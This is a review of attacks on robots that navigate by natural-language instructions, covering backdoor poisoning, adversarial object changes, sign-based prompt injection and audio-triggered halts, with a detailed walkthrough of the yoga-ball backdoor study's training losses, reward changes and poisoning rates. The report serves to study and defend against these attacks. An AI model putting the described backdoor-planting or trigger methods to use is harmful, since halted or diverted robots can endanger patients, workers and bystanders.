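# Security risks of robots that navigate by natural-language instructions, and the harm that triggered abnormal behaviour can do

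## How a robot follows directions in words, and what a trigger is

Some robots navigate by following directions in ordinary language. The user says or types something like "go past the sofa and stop at the stairs", and the robot's model chooses movements based on those words and its camera images, without a map of the building or coordinates for the goal. Researchers call this task vision-and-language navigation (VLN). A navigation agent is a real or simulated robot that performs this task, in a building it may never have seen. Most of these agents have existed only in simulation, but companies now also run them on wheeled and four-legged robots.

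A navigation agent acts on what it sees and reads, so an attacker can influence it by planting something for it to see or read. Security researchers have shown, mostly in simulation, that an object, a sign, a changed texture or a sentence can make an agent stop early, leave its route or do something harmful. In this report, abnormal behaviour means an action that an attacker has caused and that departs from the user's instruction or from safe conduct. A trigger is the object, pattern or text whose appearance sets off that behaviour. In one experiment, an agent with a tampered model stopped when a yoga ball came into view, regardless of where its route should have ended. These robots move among people, so stopping or turning in the wrong place can hurt someone.

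### One instruction, step by step

Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, gave the task its present form. In one of their instructions, the agent must go up a flight of stairs, turn right, pass a bathroom and stop beside a bed. Suppose the agent starts at the foot of the stairs. It has the instruction, the views around it and the neighbouring points it could move to (about four on average in their simulator). The model compares the words with the view towards each point, and the view towards the stairs fits best.

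On the landing, the model must use its history to determine that the agent has already climbed the stairs, because the instruction still mentions stairs and stairs are still in view. The relevant words are now those about turning right. The agent moves right, passes the bathroom door and enters the bedroom. Once it is beside the bed, no neighbouring point fits the instruction better than its current position, so it takes the STOP action, which a navigation agent uses to declare its route finished and end the episode.

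Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, write this procedure as a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability:

$$\pi(a_t \mid I, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Here *I* is the instruction, *o_t* is what the agent observes at step *t*, the earlier observations are its history, and *a_t* is the action it takes. The available actions are moving to a neighbouring point and STOP, which ends the episode. The episode also ends if the agent runs out of steps. The formula does not distinguish a sofa that belongs in the room from an object that somebody left there to be seen, because both are part of *o_t*.

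An agent uses the STOP action to declare that it has finished. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that an agent which stumbles on the goal without recognising it has not done the task, so evaluators should judge it only when it declares itself done. This makes sense for measuring navigation, but it also means that a single action can abandon the whole route at any step. An attacker who wants to disable the robot only needs to make it choose STOP.

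### Room-to-Room and its scores

The standard set of test routes is Room-to-Room (R2R), which Anderson, Wu and colleagues built on Matterport3D. Matterport3D is a collection of scans of 90 real buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. It contains 10,800 panoramic views, taken at about the height of a standing person and roughly 2.25 metres apart. The simulator links two viewpoints if they are no more than 5 metres apart and a robot could pass between them. An agent moves by picking a linked viewpoint and arrives there at once, so the simulation leaves out rolling, slipping and collisions.

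The researchers sampled 7,189 routes from these graphs, with an average length of 10 metres and four to six moves each. Crowd workers wrote three instructions per route, for a total of 21,567, averaging 29 words. The test routes run through 18 buildings that the agents never see in training. The researchers say that the scanned homes are unusually tidy and often luxurious, and that the scans contain very few people or animals. An experiment on R2R can therefore show an agent abandoning its route, but can rarely show it running into someone.

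Two scores recur throughout the literature. Success rate (SR) is the share of routes on which the agent stops close enough to the goal, which in R2R means less than 3 metres away along a walkable path. SPL, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed, weights each success by how short the path was compared with the shortest one:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_N}{N}$$

*N* is the number of routes and *c_i* is the credit for route *i*. A failed route scores 0. A successful route scores its shortest possible length divided by the distance the agent travelled, up to a maximum of 1. For example, suppose an agent attempts four routes, each with a shortest possible length of 10 metres. On the first, it walks 10 metres and stops at the goal, which scores 1. On the second, it reaches the goal after travelling 20 metres, which scores 0.5. On the third, it walks past the goal and stops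 6 metres beyond it, and on the fourth, it stops after 2 metres, so both score 0. SR is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and SPL is 1.5 divided by 4, or 0.375.

These metrics are too coarse for assessing security. An agent that gets lost scores 0, and so does one that an attacker has halted in a doorway. SPL counts only distance, so it does not penalise an agent for turning on the spot, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out. R2R scores only the end point, so an agent that passes through a room it should not have entered still succeeds if it stops in the right place. Anderson, Chang and colleagues suggested optionally reporting contact with obstacles alongside SPL.

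The first R2R model, a recurrent network that read the instruction word by word, succeeded on 20.4% of the test routes. People given the same information succeeded on 86.4%, and an agent that set off in a random direction succeeded on 13.2%. The model would have scored 26.6% if it had always stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal, so some of its failures came from stopping in the wrong place.

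### Three designs

Later models replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, a network that weighs every part of its input against every other part. A common target in attack research is HAMT, which *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) presents as the first end-to-end transformer for the task. HAMT takes in the instruction, the current views and the agent's history. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation by Generating Future-View Image Semantics* (2023) describes one encoder that condenses each past panorama into a summary and a second that relates those summaries to one another in order, along with the action the agent took at each step. Each current view is marked to show whether the agent can move that way. HAMT's developers first trained it on auxiliary exercises, then improved its route-following with reinforcement learning, which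 rewards good outcomes. RecBert, another transformer from the same period, carries a single running state from step to step instead of a full record of past panoramas. Both models learn to navigate from route data, and both can only choose a neighbouring point or STOP.

NavGPT and MapGPT instead leave the decision to a general-purpose language model that was not trained on routes. NavGPT turns the views around the agent into written descriptions and asks the model to reason about the next move. MapGPT adds a map, written in words, of the places the agent has come across so far. Dorbala and Manocha (2026), in *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation*, find that language models in this planning role sometimes produce plans that make no sense in the building at hand. The user's instruction and the description of the scene arrive as text in the same prompt, which is the important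 feature for security.

The navigation models of 2026 combine the two ideas. Their developers start with a large model that already handles images and language and train it on millions of navigation examples. These models also no longer use the graph. R2R-CE places the R2R routes in continuous space, where the agent has to travel the distance between points, and RxR-CE does the same for a set of longer routes with longer instructions.

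The model in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) takes the camera history as input and outputs eight waypoints, each a position and a heading. A separate planner can break a long errand into parts and pass each part to the model as a sentence. The model in *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single ordinary camera. It marks the spot in the image where the robot should go next, about once every two seconds, and a much smaller network turns that spot into a path around obstacles ten times a second. ABot-N1 (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a slow model that writes out its reasoning and marks points in the image, and a fast model that uses both to steer.

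| Model | Cameras | R2R-CE: SR / SPL | RxR-CE: SR / SPL | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav (8 billion parameters) | Four | 72.1% / 66.6% | 76.5% / 65.7% | Unitree Go2 (four legs), running the smaller version with 4 billion parameters |
| Robostral Navigate (8 billion parameters) | One | 77.4% / 74.2% | 75.1% / 68.7% | Galaxea R1, Hiwonder JetAuto |
| ABot-N1 | Three | 70.9% / 67.5% | 73.9% / 63.9% | AMap TuTu (four legs) |

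All the scores in the table come from simulated buildings that were new to the models. The newest systems can do more than follow a route. ABot-N1 can follow a particular person through a crowd, and in simulated shopping districts it came within 2 metres of the right shop entrance in 77.3% of attempts. In outdoor demonstrations, the robot waited for a green light before crossing and found restaurants by recognising their signs. The same Robostral Navigate weights run on two robots with quite different builds.

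It is much less certain how well these robots follow directions outside simulation. Majumdar and colleagues give no success rate for their physical robots, and their benchmark runs used the simulator's own pathfinder to move between waypoints. Gong and colleagues show their robot in selected episodes, running a smaller version of the design they first describe. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between simulation and reality for several systems, in ten real settings. A method that goes straight from colour images to actions fell from 61% in simulation to 22% on the robot, while a system that separates choosing waypoints from controlling movement reached 51%. A score of 77% on R2R-CE therefore does not mean a robot would reach 77% in a hospital corridor. The low real-world figures also complicate any study of attacks, because bystanders have little reason to suspect an attacker when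 a robot fails this often without one.

### What the attacker has to control

The most useful way to group attacks on navigation agents is by what the attacker needs access to: the model's training, the robot's surroundings, the text it reads, or the instruction itself.

Someone who can influence training can change the model before it reaches a robot. Poisoning is tampering with training data or training updates, often to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger that leaves the model's other behaviour normal. The yoga ball was a trigger for such a backdoor. Because a backdoored agent follows ordinary routes as well as a clean one, testers cannot detect the backdoor from its SR and SPL unless the test routes contain the trigger. The training data is also too large for anyone to check by eye; Qwen-RobotNav, for example, was trained on 15.6 million samples.

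Other attackers change the robot's surroundings instead of its model. An adversarial change is a change to an object, the lighting or an image, chosen to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. Navigation models are fragile enough to make this plausible. Dorbala and Manocha warn that when one model does everything from perception to action, a slightly different camera angle can break its output entirely. An attacker deliberately searches for changes that have this effect. The difficulty of the search depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals and calculate which change will push its output furthest. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and must use trial and error or design the change on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. The distinction applies to the other kinds of attack too, and anyone can have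 white-box access to a model whose developer publishes its weights.

Text gives attackers another, newer way to interfere with a robot. Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user that a language model treats as an instruction. HAMT is not very exposed to it, because the only words it processes as language are those in the user's instruction. Newer systems are designed to read their surroundings. The Qwen Team lists reading signs among the skills a robot needs in an unfamiliar place, and ABot-N1 could not find a named shop without reading signs. A robot that can read a shop sign can also read a sign that an attacker has put up where the camera will pass, and the attacker needs no access to the model or its training to do this.

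The remaining route of attack is the instruction itself. The attacker is the person giving the order, either a user with bad intentions or someone who has taken over the user's channel to the robot. The scene needs no trigger and the cameras capture it correctly, so protection depends on whether the system refuses the order. HAMT and RecBert cannot refuse, because their closest available output is STOP. A language model can refuse in words, but that protects people only if the robot then stays where it is.

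Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect. The definition of that effect varies between studies. It may be a single STOP when the robot sees an object, a route that ends in the wrong room, or a harmful plan that no robot carries out. Two studies that both report 90% may therefore have measured very different dangers.

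## Why a wrong movement can do serious harm

An attack success rate does not measure how much damage the attack would do on a real robot. In *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, the study with the yoga ball, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that triggered abnormal behaviour could have "catastrophic consequences" in security-sensitive settings. These are places where a wrong movement can endanger people, privacy, property or an essential operation. They expect navigation agents to work in homes, production plants and hospitals. Their warning is based on argument, because their experiments measured how often the agent stopped but not the harm a stop would do.

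A wrong movement can do serious harm for five reasons. The robot acts on the model's decision with no person in between. One wrong turn affects later steps. A STOP cancels every remaining task. Ordinary tests don't detect a hidden trigger. One shared model can fail on many robots at once. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

### From a decision to a movement

A person has to read a chatbot's harmful answer and act on it, but on a robot, software acts on the model's output. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 58 attack records, describes how code, motion planners and controllers turn that output into movement. An attacker who can change the information the model relies on therefore doesn't need access to the motors. Another survey, *From bits to atoms* (2026), includes cloud services and data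 in the same chain, so the fault can begin far from the robot.

How much other software sits between the model and the wheels depends on the design. Dorbala and Manocha distinguish models that only interpret the scene, models that plan a series of subgoals for a separate controller, and models that go directly from images to movement. A separate controller may be able to reject a bad move.

Real-world tests by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much that chance helps. Their camera-only system, which chose its own small movements, hit something in 51% of 100 runs. The system with a separate planner, a map and a laser scanner (LiDAR) collided in 7%. The two systems differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the design alone, and no attacker was involved. The planner-based system's collisions all happened in two of the ten settings, where it ran into stairs that were lower than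 the scanner's beam.

Obstacle avoidance can keep a diverted robot from hitting the furniture, but it does not check whether the robot is going to the right place, so the robot can still enter the wrong bedroom. The case that a wrong movement can do serious harm is therefore strong for halts, detours and unwanted entries, and weaker for collisions. Liu and colleagues also warn against overstating the case, because many attacks that get a harmful answer out of a model fail on the robot when the action is out of reach, the robot lacks the skill or a collision check intervenes.

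### Wrong turns and false stops

A navigation agent makes each choice from wherever the last one left it. Suppose the instruction is "leave the kitchen, take the second door on the left and wait by the bed". If the robot turns the wrong way out of the kitchen, the second door on the left is a different door. The robot then enters the wrong room even if it follows the rest of the instruction perfectly and the attacker's object is out of sight. Liu and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which a small error changes the next camera view, which changes the next choice.

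Agents can also recover from mistakes. *AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which attacks agents by disturbing their camera images, lists self-correction among the things that make navigation hard to attack. Self-correction is not very dependable on real robots, though. Wang and colleagues' planner-based system records the places it has visited so that it can go back after a mistake, yet it failed all ten instructions that involved turning round and returning somewhere. The camera-only system completed two of the ten. Both systems failed partly because they often reached the right place and then kept going.

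An attacker will also find it harder to steer a robot than to stop it. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) changed the appearance of objects in simulated buildings. On routes not used to prepare the attack, the agent stopped early in 75% of cases but reached the attacker's chosen destination in only 20%. In the steering test on R2R, the agent still completed the user's route 54% of the time, compared with 82% without the attack.

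A false STOP has more predictable effects. He et al. chose it as the abnormal behaviour to trigger partly because a robot has to stop in the right place before it can do anything there, such as pick something up. If a robot on its way to collect a box of medicine stops in the corridor, it also fails to collect and deliver the box.

A false STOP can also look like success, because the agent uses the same action to signal that it has arrived. A planner that gives the navigation model one part of an errand at a time might then start the next part in the wrong place. Robots already stop in the wrong place without an attacker. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' better system fell from 51% to 37% when the stopping place also had to match the words of the instruction. For example, a robot told to stop outside a door failed if it stopped just inside.

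A user who notices the robot standing still can repeat the instruction, but this works only if the trigger is no longer in view. *FreezeVLA* (2025), which studies models that turn images and words directly into robot movements, explains why a forced halt can last. A wrong movement shifts the camera, which often spoils the attack, but a frozen robot's camera stays pointed at the image that froze it.

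### A fault that tests miss, on many robots at once

Good evidence shows that an agent with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. The HAMT agent that He and colleagues tampered with completed 66.18% of ordinary routes, compared with 65.90% for the clean one. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that good results on clean tasks do not make a model trustworthy, because attackers design backdoors to preserve those results.

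The average distance between the agent's final position and the goal did rise, from 3.70 metres to 5.85 metres, in the model triggered by a yoga ball, but it barely changed with the other two triggers, a painting and a door. A tester would need a clean copy of the same model to notice the difference. Attacks that alter an object or put up a sign need no backdoor, and ordinary tests miss them because the altered object or sign isn't there.

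One model can also end up on many robots. In the scenario that He and colleagues assume, the attacker uploads the tampered model to a public platform, where other people download it. Companies also share software within their own fleets. According to Robot.com's press release *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), the company's delivery, transport, advertising and humanoid robots all run on the same software stack. The humanoid robot market is also concentrated. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global that manufacturers shipped 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, about 75% of them from AGIBOT and Unitree. Two robots from one manufacturer may run different models, but they are more likely to share one than robots from different manufacturers.

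An example with invented numbers shows why sharing matters. Suppose a hospital has 40 robots. In one case, each robot halts on 1% of shifts, for reasons unrelated to the others. The chance that none of them halts on a given shift is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.669$$

In the other case, all 40 robots run the same model, and on 1% of shifts a trigger appears in front of every one of them.

| Invented example: 40 robots on one shift | Independent halts | One shared trigger |
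|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots halted | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that no robot halts | 66.9% | 99% |
| Chance that one or two halt | 32.4% | 0% |
| Chance that all 40 halt | 1 in $10^{80}$ | 1% |

The two fleets have the same average, so a manager who looked only at that would think them equally reliable. Two spare robots would be enough on more than 99% of shifts if the halts were independent. But spares that run the same model would also halt in response to a shared trigger, and an attacker can choose the shift on which this happens.

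The example assumes that every robot encounters the trigger, which is the worst case. A single object in one corridor would stop only the robots that pass it. Shared failure is a greater concern when the trigger is a common object, such as a type of door, or when it reaches the whole fleet through a shared channel.

### What it would cost, and to whom

The attack studies mention these settings in a sentence or two and do not measure the resulting harm, so most of it has to be inferred from the work the robot does.

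In homes, the main concern is a robot entering private rooms. He et al. mention bedrooms and rooms that hold valuables. A robot that enters a bedroom brings a camera with it, which invades the privacy of anyone inside. The intrusion is worse if someone outside the house can see the images. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that owners of NEO, a home robot made by 1X, can schedule a remote expert to supervise it. A robot that halts is mostly a nuisance, unless somebody depends on it for medicine or for help getting up. A detour could take the robot to the top of the stairs, and a collision would be most dangerous for a small child or a frail adult.

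When a hospital robot halts, the harm depends on what it is carrying, because an urgent drug can't wait the way clean linen usually can. Staff lose time looking for the robot, and if it blocks a corridor, it can delay a patient who is being moved in a bed. A detour could leave medicine with the wrong patient. A robot that wrongly enters an isolation room could spread infection, and one that wrongly enters an examination room would violate a patient's privacy. A collision could knock over someone who is already unsteady.

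**Production plants.** Li and colleagues argue that even a small deviation or an unexpected stop can disrupt production, damage equipment or endanger workers. In a scenario from He and colleagues, an attacker halts a robot in a particular plant to reduce the plant's output. Market Business News reports that in a pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, the Figure 02 humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. If a production line relied on a robot working at that speed, a ten-minute halt would leave it about 12 parts short. That would cost the company money, but a collision, or a robot entering an area where people did not expect it, could harm workers.

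Yang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who diverts a delivery robot to a place the attacker chooses. The thief could then take the customer's parcel and perhaps the operator's robot. A 20% success rate might be enough for a thief if many robots pass the same spot. A robot that halts on a pavement can force a wheelchair user into the road, and a collision would injure a pedestrian. A robot could also enter a private garden or the lobby of a building uninvited, bringing a camera with it.

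In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, an attacker makes a surveillance drone end its rounds early. The halt itself damages nothing, but it leaves the rest of the site unwatched, and a burglar could choose which part. If the system logs the round as complete, the guards have no reason to check. A detour has the same effect while the drone still appears to be working. A drone that enters the wrong area could record people where they expect privacy, and it could fall on someone after a collision.

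### Which robots do this work in late 2026

Robots that take instructions in words are now on sale, but few commercial examples clearly involve a robot using those instructions to choose its route. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) reports that robots can follow spoken instructions in cluttered spaces. It also cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that entertainment, research and data collection together made up over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of humanoid shipments for the same period. The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently, since a robot hired to dance at a trade fair arguably counts as both commercial and entertainment. Neither figure measures how many robots work in security-sensitive settings.

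Factories are furthest along. Infobae's *Startup de exingenieros de SpaceX y Apple presenta sus primeros robots humanoides* (2026) reports the first commercial installation by Noble Machines, whose operators can teach its industrial humanoids through natural-language instructions, demonstrations and gestures. Robot.com offers R-noid to industrial, healthcare and hotel customers, among others. R-noid's main model turns a written instruction into arm and hand movements, but the company is working with a different supplier on the robot's autonomy in real-world spaces, so it is unclear whether a natural-language instruction could change its route. At BMW, the Figure 02 robot worked behind additional barriers and partitions.

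Home robots are still at the trial stage. In results from September 2026, Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. 1X is taking pre-orders for NEO, which will arrive with basic autonomy and the option of remote human help. Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* (2026) reports that the Chinese company GigaAI plans to put 100 pilot units of its SeeLight S1 in employees' homes, and to start deploying it in Wuhan in the first half of 2027.

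The hospital and patrol examples are demonstrations. Playtech's *Robotul care nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni* (2026) describes a Unitree model that controls a humanoid's whole body in response to speech and camera images. Unitree intends it for homes, hospitals and care centres, but has not clearly stated its error rates, its reaction times in dangerous situations or when customers can buy it. The American company Foundation has reportedly demonstrated autonomous navigation and human detection to the Department of Homeland Security, hoping to sell robots to patrol the southern border.

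Many other robots do not navigate by language. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, but conventional ones carry out tasks programmed in advance. A cart that drives between stored points on a fixed map does not choose its route from words and images either, so a trigger aimed at a language-guided model would not divert it. Some delivery companies use semi-autonomous vehicles, with workers in low-wage countries each overseeing a small fleet.

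Research robots can choose their routes from instructions, but they often fail. *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) tested one navigation system on a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a drone in unfamiliar places, and reached success rates of 40% to 42%. Two end-to-end methods reached 16% and 20%. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026), which tested a robot that steers like a car, found a drop of about 19% in SPL between simulation and reality. Its researchers plan to have manual override controls for their first outdoor runs. Such failure rates give a hospital good reason to keep a person near the robot, and that person can also limit the damage from an attack.

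### When stopping is safe, and when it isn't

The best counter-argument is that stopping a machine normally makes it safe, which is why industrial machines have emergency stop buttons. A stationary robot won't run into anyone, and many robots are slow and light enough for a person to step around them or move them out of the way. GigaAI says the SeeLight S1's sensors will freeze its movements as soon as it touches a child or a pet. In Unitree's demonstration, a humanoid adjusting a hospital bed stops when the user tells it to.

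He et al. propose using their backdoor for protection. An owner could have the robot trained to stop before entering a bedroom, whatever instruction it receives. On this view, an attacker who forces a STOP only makes the robot do what a cautious engineer would want.

The counter-argument is mostly right for a small indoor robot with someone nearby, where the attack wastes a few minutes. It is weaker for larger machines. A robot strong enough for hard physical work is probably also dangerous to people near it, as Hindustan Times points out. Each robot also gets less attention as one person supervises more of them, and a supervisor who can quickly restart one halted robot may take a long time to restart 40.

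A forced STOP also differs from an emergency stop. A person or a sensor sets off an emergency stop because there is danger, whereas an attacker chooses when and where to force a STOP. There are several situations in which that can do harm:

- Someone needs the robot to continue, because it is carrying urgent medicine or watching a building.
- The robot is in a bad place. ABot-N1's outdoor robot crosses roads at green lights, and if it halted halfway across it would be standing in traffic. A robot in a fire exit could block an evacuation.
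- The machine is moving fast or flying. *FreezeVLA* gives the example of a vehicle that stops suddenly and causes a collision. A drone that stops moving forward still has to stay in the air or find somewhere to land.
- The robot is supporting a load or a person. Freezing while it helps somebody out of bed could leave them stuck or make them fall.

An attacker can also exploit the safety stop. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that adds a few words to a robot's audio input. The words sound like a plausible safety concern, so the robot halts to protect people. The attack stopped the robot completely in up to 98.3% of attempts. Making a robot quicker to stop therefore reduces the danger from wrong movements but increases the danger from unnecessary stops. The choice is easy for a cleaning robot in a living room, because an unnecessary stop does little harm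 there. A hospital that depends on robots for urgent deliveries also needs another way to get medicine to patients when the robots all stop.

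## An everyday object that makes the robot stop

The yoga-ball study by He and colleagues is the most direct test of whether an attacker can make a navigation agent choose STOP. They trained two simulated agents, HAMT and RecBert, to stop as soon as a particular object came into view: a yoga ball, a wall painting or a door. In the main tests, both agents stopped every time they saw the object. This is strong evidence that someone who controls training can plant such a backdoor, but much weaker evidence of how often it would work on a robot in a real building.

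### An attacker who publishes the model

The attacker in this scenario controls all of the training. They can tamper with the data, decide what the training rewards, and publish the finished model for others to download. After that, they don't need to access the robot or know the building's layout.

Attackers need an object that the model is trained to react to and that is also in the building. They can use a photograph of something already there, which might come from a property listing, or place an object of their own inside. Placing an object requires someone to go in, but nobody is likely to question a yoga ball in an exercise room. Earlier backdoor research mostly used artificial patterns, such as a black-and-white patch, which people are more likely to notice.

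He and colleagues picked three objects that appear in Matterport3D's scans of the test houses. To make poisoned training scenes, they pasted a picture of the object into photographs of other houses and marked STOP as the correct action there. These scenes made up 20% of the training data. In the main tests, the agent saw the object where it stood in a scanned house it had not been trained on, with nothing pasted in.

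The paper describes these as tests in "physical space", but they used scans of real objects and no robot.

### How the agent learns to stop

HAMT learns in stages. First, an image encoder learns to turn each picture into features, a list of numbers representing what the picture contains. The agent then learns to copy correct routes (imitation learning) and finally improves through reinforcement learning. He and colleagues interfered with every stage, then switched their changes on one at a time to see what each contributed.

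The simplest attack changes the penalty used in imitation learning. Training normally penalises the agent for choosing a different move from the one in the example route. When the trigger is in view, it instead penalises every action except STOP. This change alone gave an attack success rate of 75% for the yoga ball (39 of 52 test instructions). The attack failed on the rest because the encoder had never learned to treat the ball as important. Its features for scenes with the ball were mixed in with those for ordinary scenes, so the agent had little basis for deciding when to stop.

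The next change therefore ties the trigger to a word. HAMT's image features have to work alongside text features, so the researchers took the text features of the word "Stop" and trained the image encoder to bring scenes with the trigger close to them:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \cos(f_{\text{trigger}}, f_{\text{Stop}})$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the loss falls to zero when a picture of the ball has the same direction as the word. With this loss, attack success fell to 2%, or one instruction out of 52, and the agent also became bad at ordinary navigation. The encoder had reduced the loss by moving every picture towards "Stop", whether or not it contained a ball. Even so, the agent kept moving at the trigger, presumably because moving on was the right answer in most of its training scenes and it could no longer tell the scenes apart.

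A further loss closes off the shortcut. It compares the tampered encoder with the original one on the same clean picture, and penalises any difference:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = 1 - \cos(f_{\text{original}}, f_{\text{tampered}})$$

An added constraint keeps the model's representations of clean pictures where they were, so only those of pictures with the trigger move towards "Stop". Attack success rose to 100%, and ordinary navigation recovered.

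Reinforcement learning then weakened the backdoor, and attack success dropped to 73%. The usual reward depends only on navigating well, so the agent partly unlearned stopping at a yoga ball halfway along a route. The last change rewards the agent for stopping when the trigger is in view and penalises it for continuing, while the normal reward applies in all other scenes. Attack success returned to 100%, and the agent kept most of the navigation improvement from reinforcement learning.

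| Training of the HAMT agent (yoga ball) | Attack success rate | SR on ordinary routes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning, no backdoor | – | 56.09% |
| Stop at the trigger | 75% | 57.34% |
| The same, with the trigger tied to "Stop" | 2% | 40.05% |
| The same, with clean features kept unchanged | 100% | 56.04% |
| The same, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning | 73% | 66.52% |
| The same, with the changed reward instead | 100% | 66.18% |

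The final SR is close to the fully trained clean agent's 65.90%. RecBert gave similar results, with SR between 59.54% and 61.40% for the three objects, compared with 60.58% for its clean version. The tampered model is the same size as the clean one and runs at the same speed. Adding the backdoor takes about 20 extra hours of training on one graphics processor.

The table's four scores for the clean agent, including the 56.09%, look like a mistake, because they are identical to those that the main results give for a finished agent with the yoga-ball backdoor. The main results put the clean agent at 55.51%, a difference too small to matter.

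The other figure, the yoga-ball model's average distance from the goal, rose from 3.57 metres with the ordinary reward to 5.85 metres with the changed one, although almost the same share of routes succeeded. If the successful routes ended as close to the goal as before, the failed ones would have to end nearly 7 metres further away on average. The paper does not explain the rise. The figure may be a misprint, because RecBert shows no comparable rise.

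### Changes to the pictures, the wording and the training data

The backdoor kept working in most of the tests by He and colleagues. They altered the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation of the pictures, sometimes enough to change the colour of the whole background. The agent with the yoga-ball backdoor still stopped every time, and its success rate on ordinary routes stayed above 60%.

Changing the instructions didn't keep the agent from stopping at the exercise ball either. The researchers tried instructions that described only the destination, much longer ones in the style of another dataset, and ones that told the agent to keep moving when it saw the ball. A user who notices the robot halting at a particular object therefore can't fix the problem by telling it to go past.

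Reducing the poisoned share of the data from 20% to 10% did not change the attack's success rate. At 5%, the fully trained agent stopped in 94% of cases. In this scenario the share hardly matters to the attacker, who owns all the training data and can poison as much as they like. It matters more to someone who can only slip examples into another developer's data.

Later work on robot arms suggests that such a person could succeed by poisoning a smaller share of the training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations, and the arms then failed an average of 93.4% of tasks when the trigger was present. The backdoor did not cause some of those failures, since one of the models failed 32.3% of tasks in the same conditions when trained only on clean data. One per cent can also be a lot of data. For Qwen-RobotNav, a navigation model trained on 15.6 million samples,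 it would be 156,000 samples.

### Why 100% proves less than it seems to

The researchers did not let the agents find their own way to the trigger. They moved each agent along the correct route until the object was in view, and then checked whether it chose STOP. This is a sensible way to test the backdoor, but it measures only the second part of this product:

$$P(\text{halt}) = P(\text{trigger in view}) \times P(\text{STOP} \mid \text{trigger in view})$$

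A robot that completes about two-thirds of its routes will sometimes take a wrong turn before it reaches the object. An attacker can make up for this by choosing a place the robot has to pass, such as the only corridor to the lifts.

The second part rests on few examples. Of the 52 instructions for the yoga ball, people wrote 12, and ChatGPT reworded them to produce the other 40. The rewordings describe the same routes, so they add little evidence. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is *p*, and each of the 12 human-written instructions is an independent trial. The chance of 12 successes in a row is then $(1-p)^{12}$. The highest failure rate that 12 successes still allow at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

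$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

So the agent could fail to stop more than one time in five and still have a reasonable chance of passing this test.

There may be even fewer than 12 independent trials. R2R has three instructions for each route, so 12 instructions probably describe only four routes. If an agent reaches the ball by the same route under different instructions, it sees the same photographs each time, so those trials are not independent.

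| Trigger | Written by people | Written by ChatGPT | Failure rate still possible | Probable number of routes | Failure rate still possible, counting routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga ball | 12 | 40 | 22% | 4 | 53% |
| Wall painting | 27 | 90 | 11% | 9 | 28% |
| Door | 24 | 80 | 12% | 8 | 31% |

The backdoor gave perfect results with both agents and all three objects. This would be extremely unlikely if it failed anywhere near half the time, so the last column does not mean that it does. However, the tests cover only three individual objects, seen from a small number of places. He and colleagues give no error bars, and say that their reporting follows the field's conventions.

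The researchers also tested many more places by pasting the yoga ball at a random point along each of 99 routes, all with instructions written by people. The agent stopped in 97% of cases, though at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. But the researchers made the training examples in the same way, so a pasted ball looks like them. The study has only a few tests with the object in its natural place, and none of those covers a large number of places.

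It is also unclear how specific the trigger is. The test of ordinary navigation left out the house that contained the trigger. The remaining houses are full of doors, yet the agent with the door backdoor scored 65.93%, so it can't have been stopping at every door. It had apparently learned one particular door. An attacker who wants to halt robots in many buildings would need an object that looks the same in all of them. The study doesn't test whether a yoga ball of another colour would also trigger the backdoor.

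*BEAT* (2025) is better designed to answer this question. It used a kitchen knife as the trigger for household agents in simulation, tested each agent in 100 scenes with the trigger and 100 without, and counted how often the backdoor went off when it shouldn't. A backdoor that often went off by mistake would be easier to discover.

Stopping was the only abnormal behaviour that He and colleagues tried, as they acknowledge. *AttackVLA* (2025), a comparison of attacks on robot arms, finds it much harder to make a robot carry out a chosen series of actions than to make it fail or freeze. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show how well a trigger could start a longer sequence of harmful actions.

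### Triggers in front of real cameras

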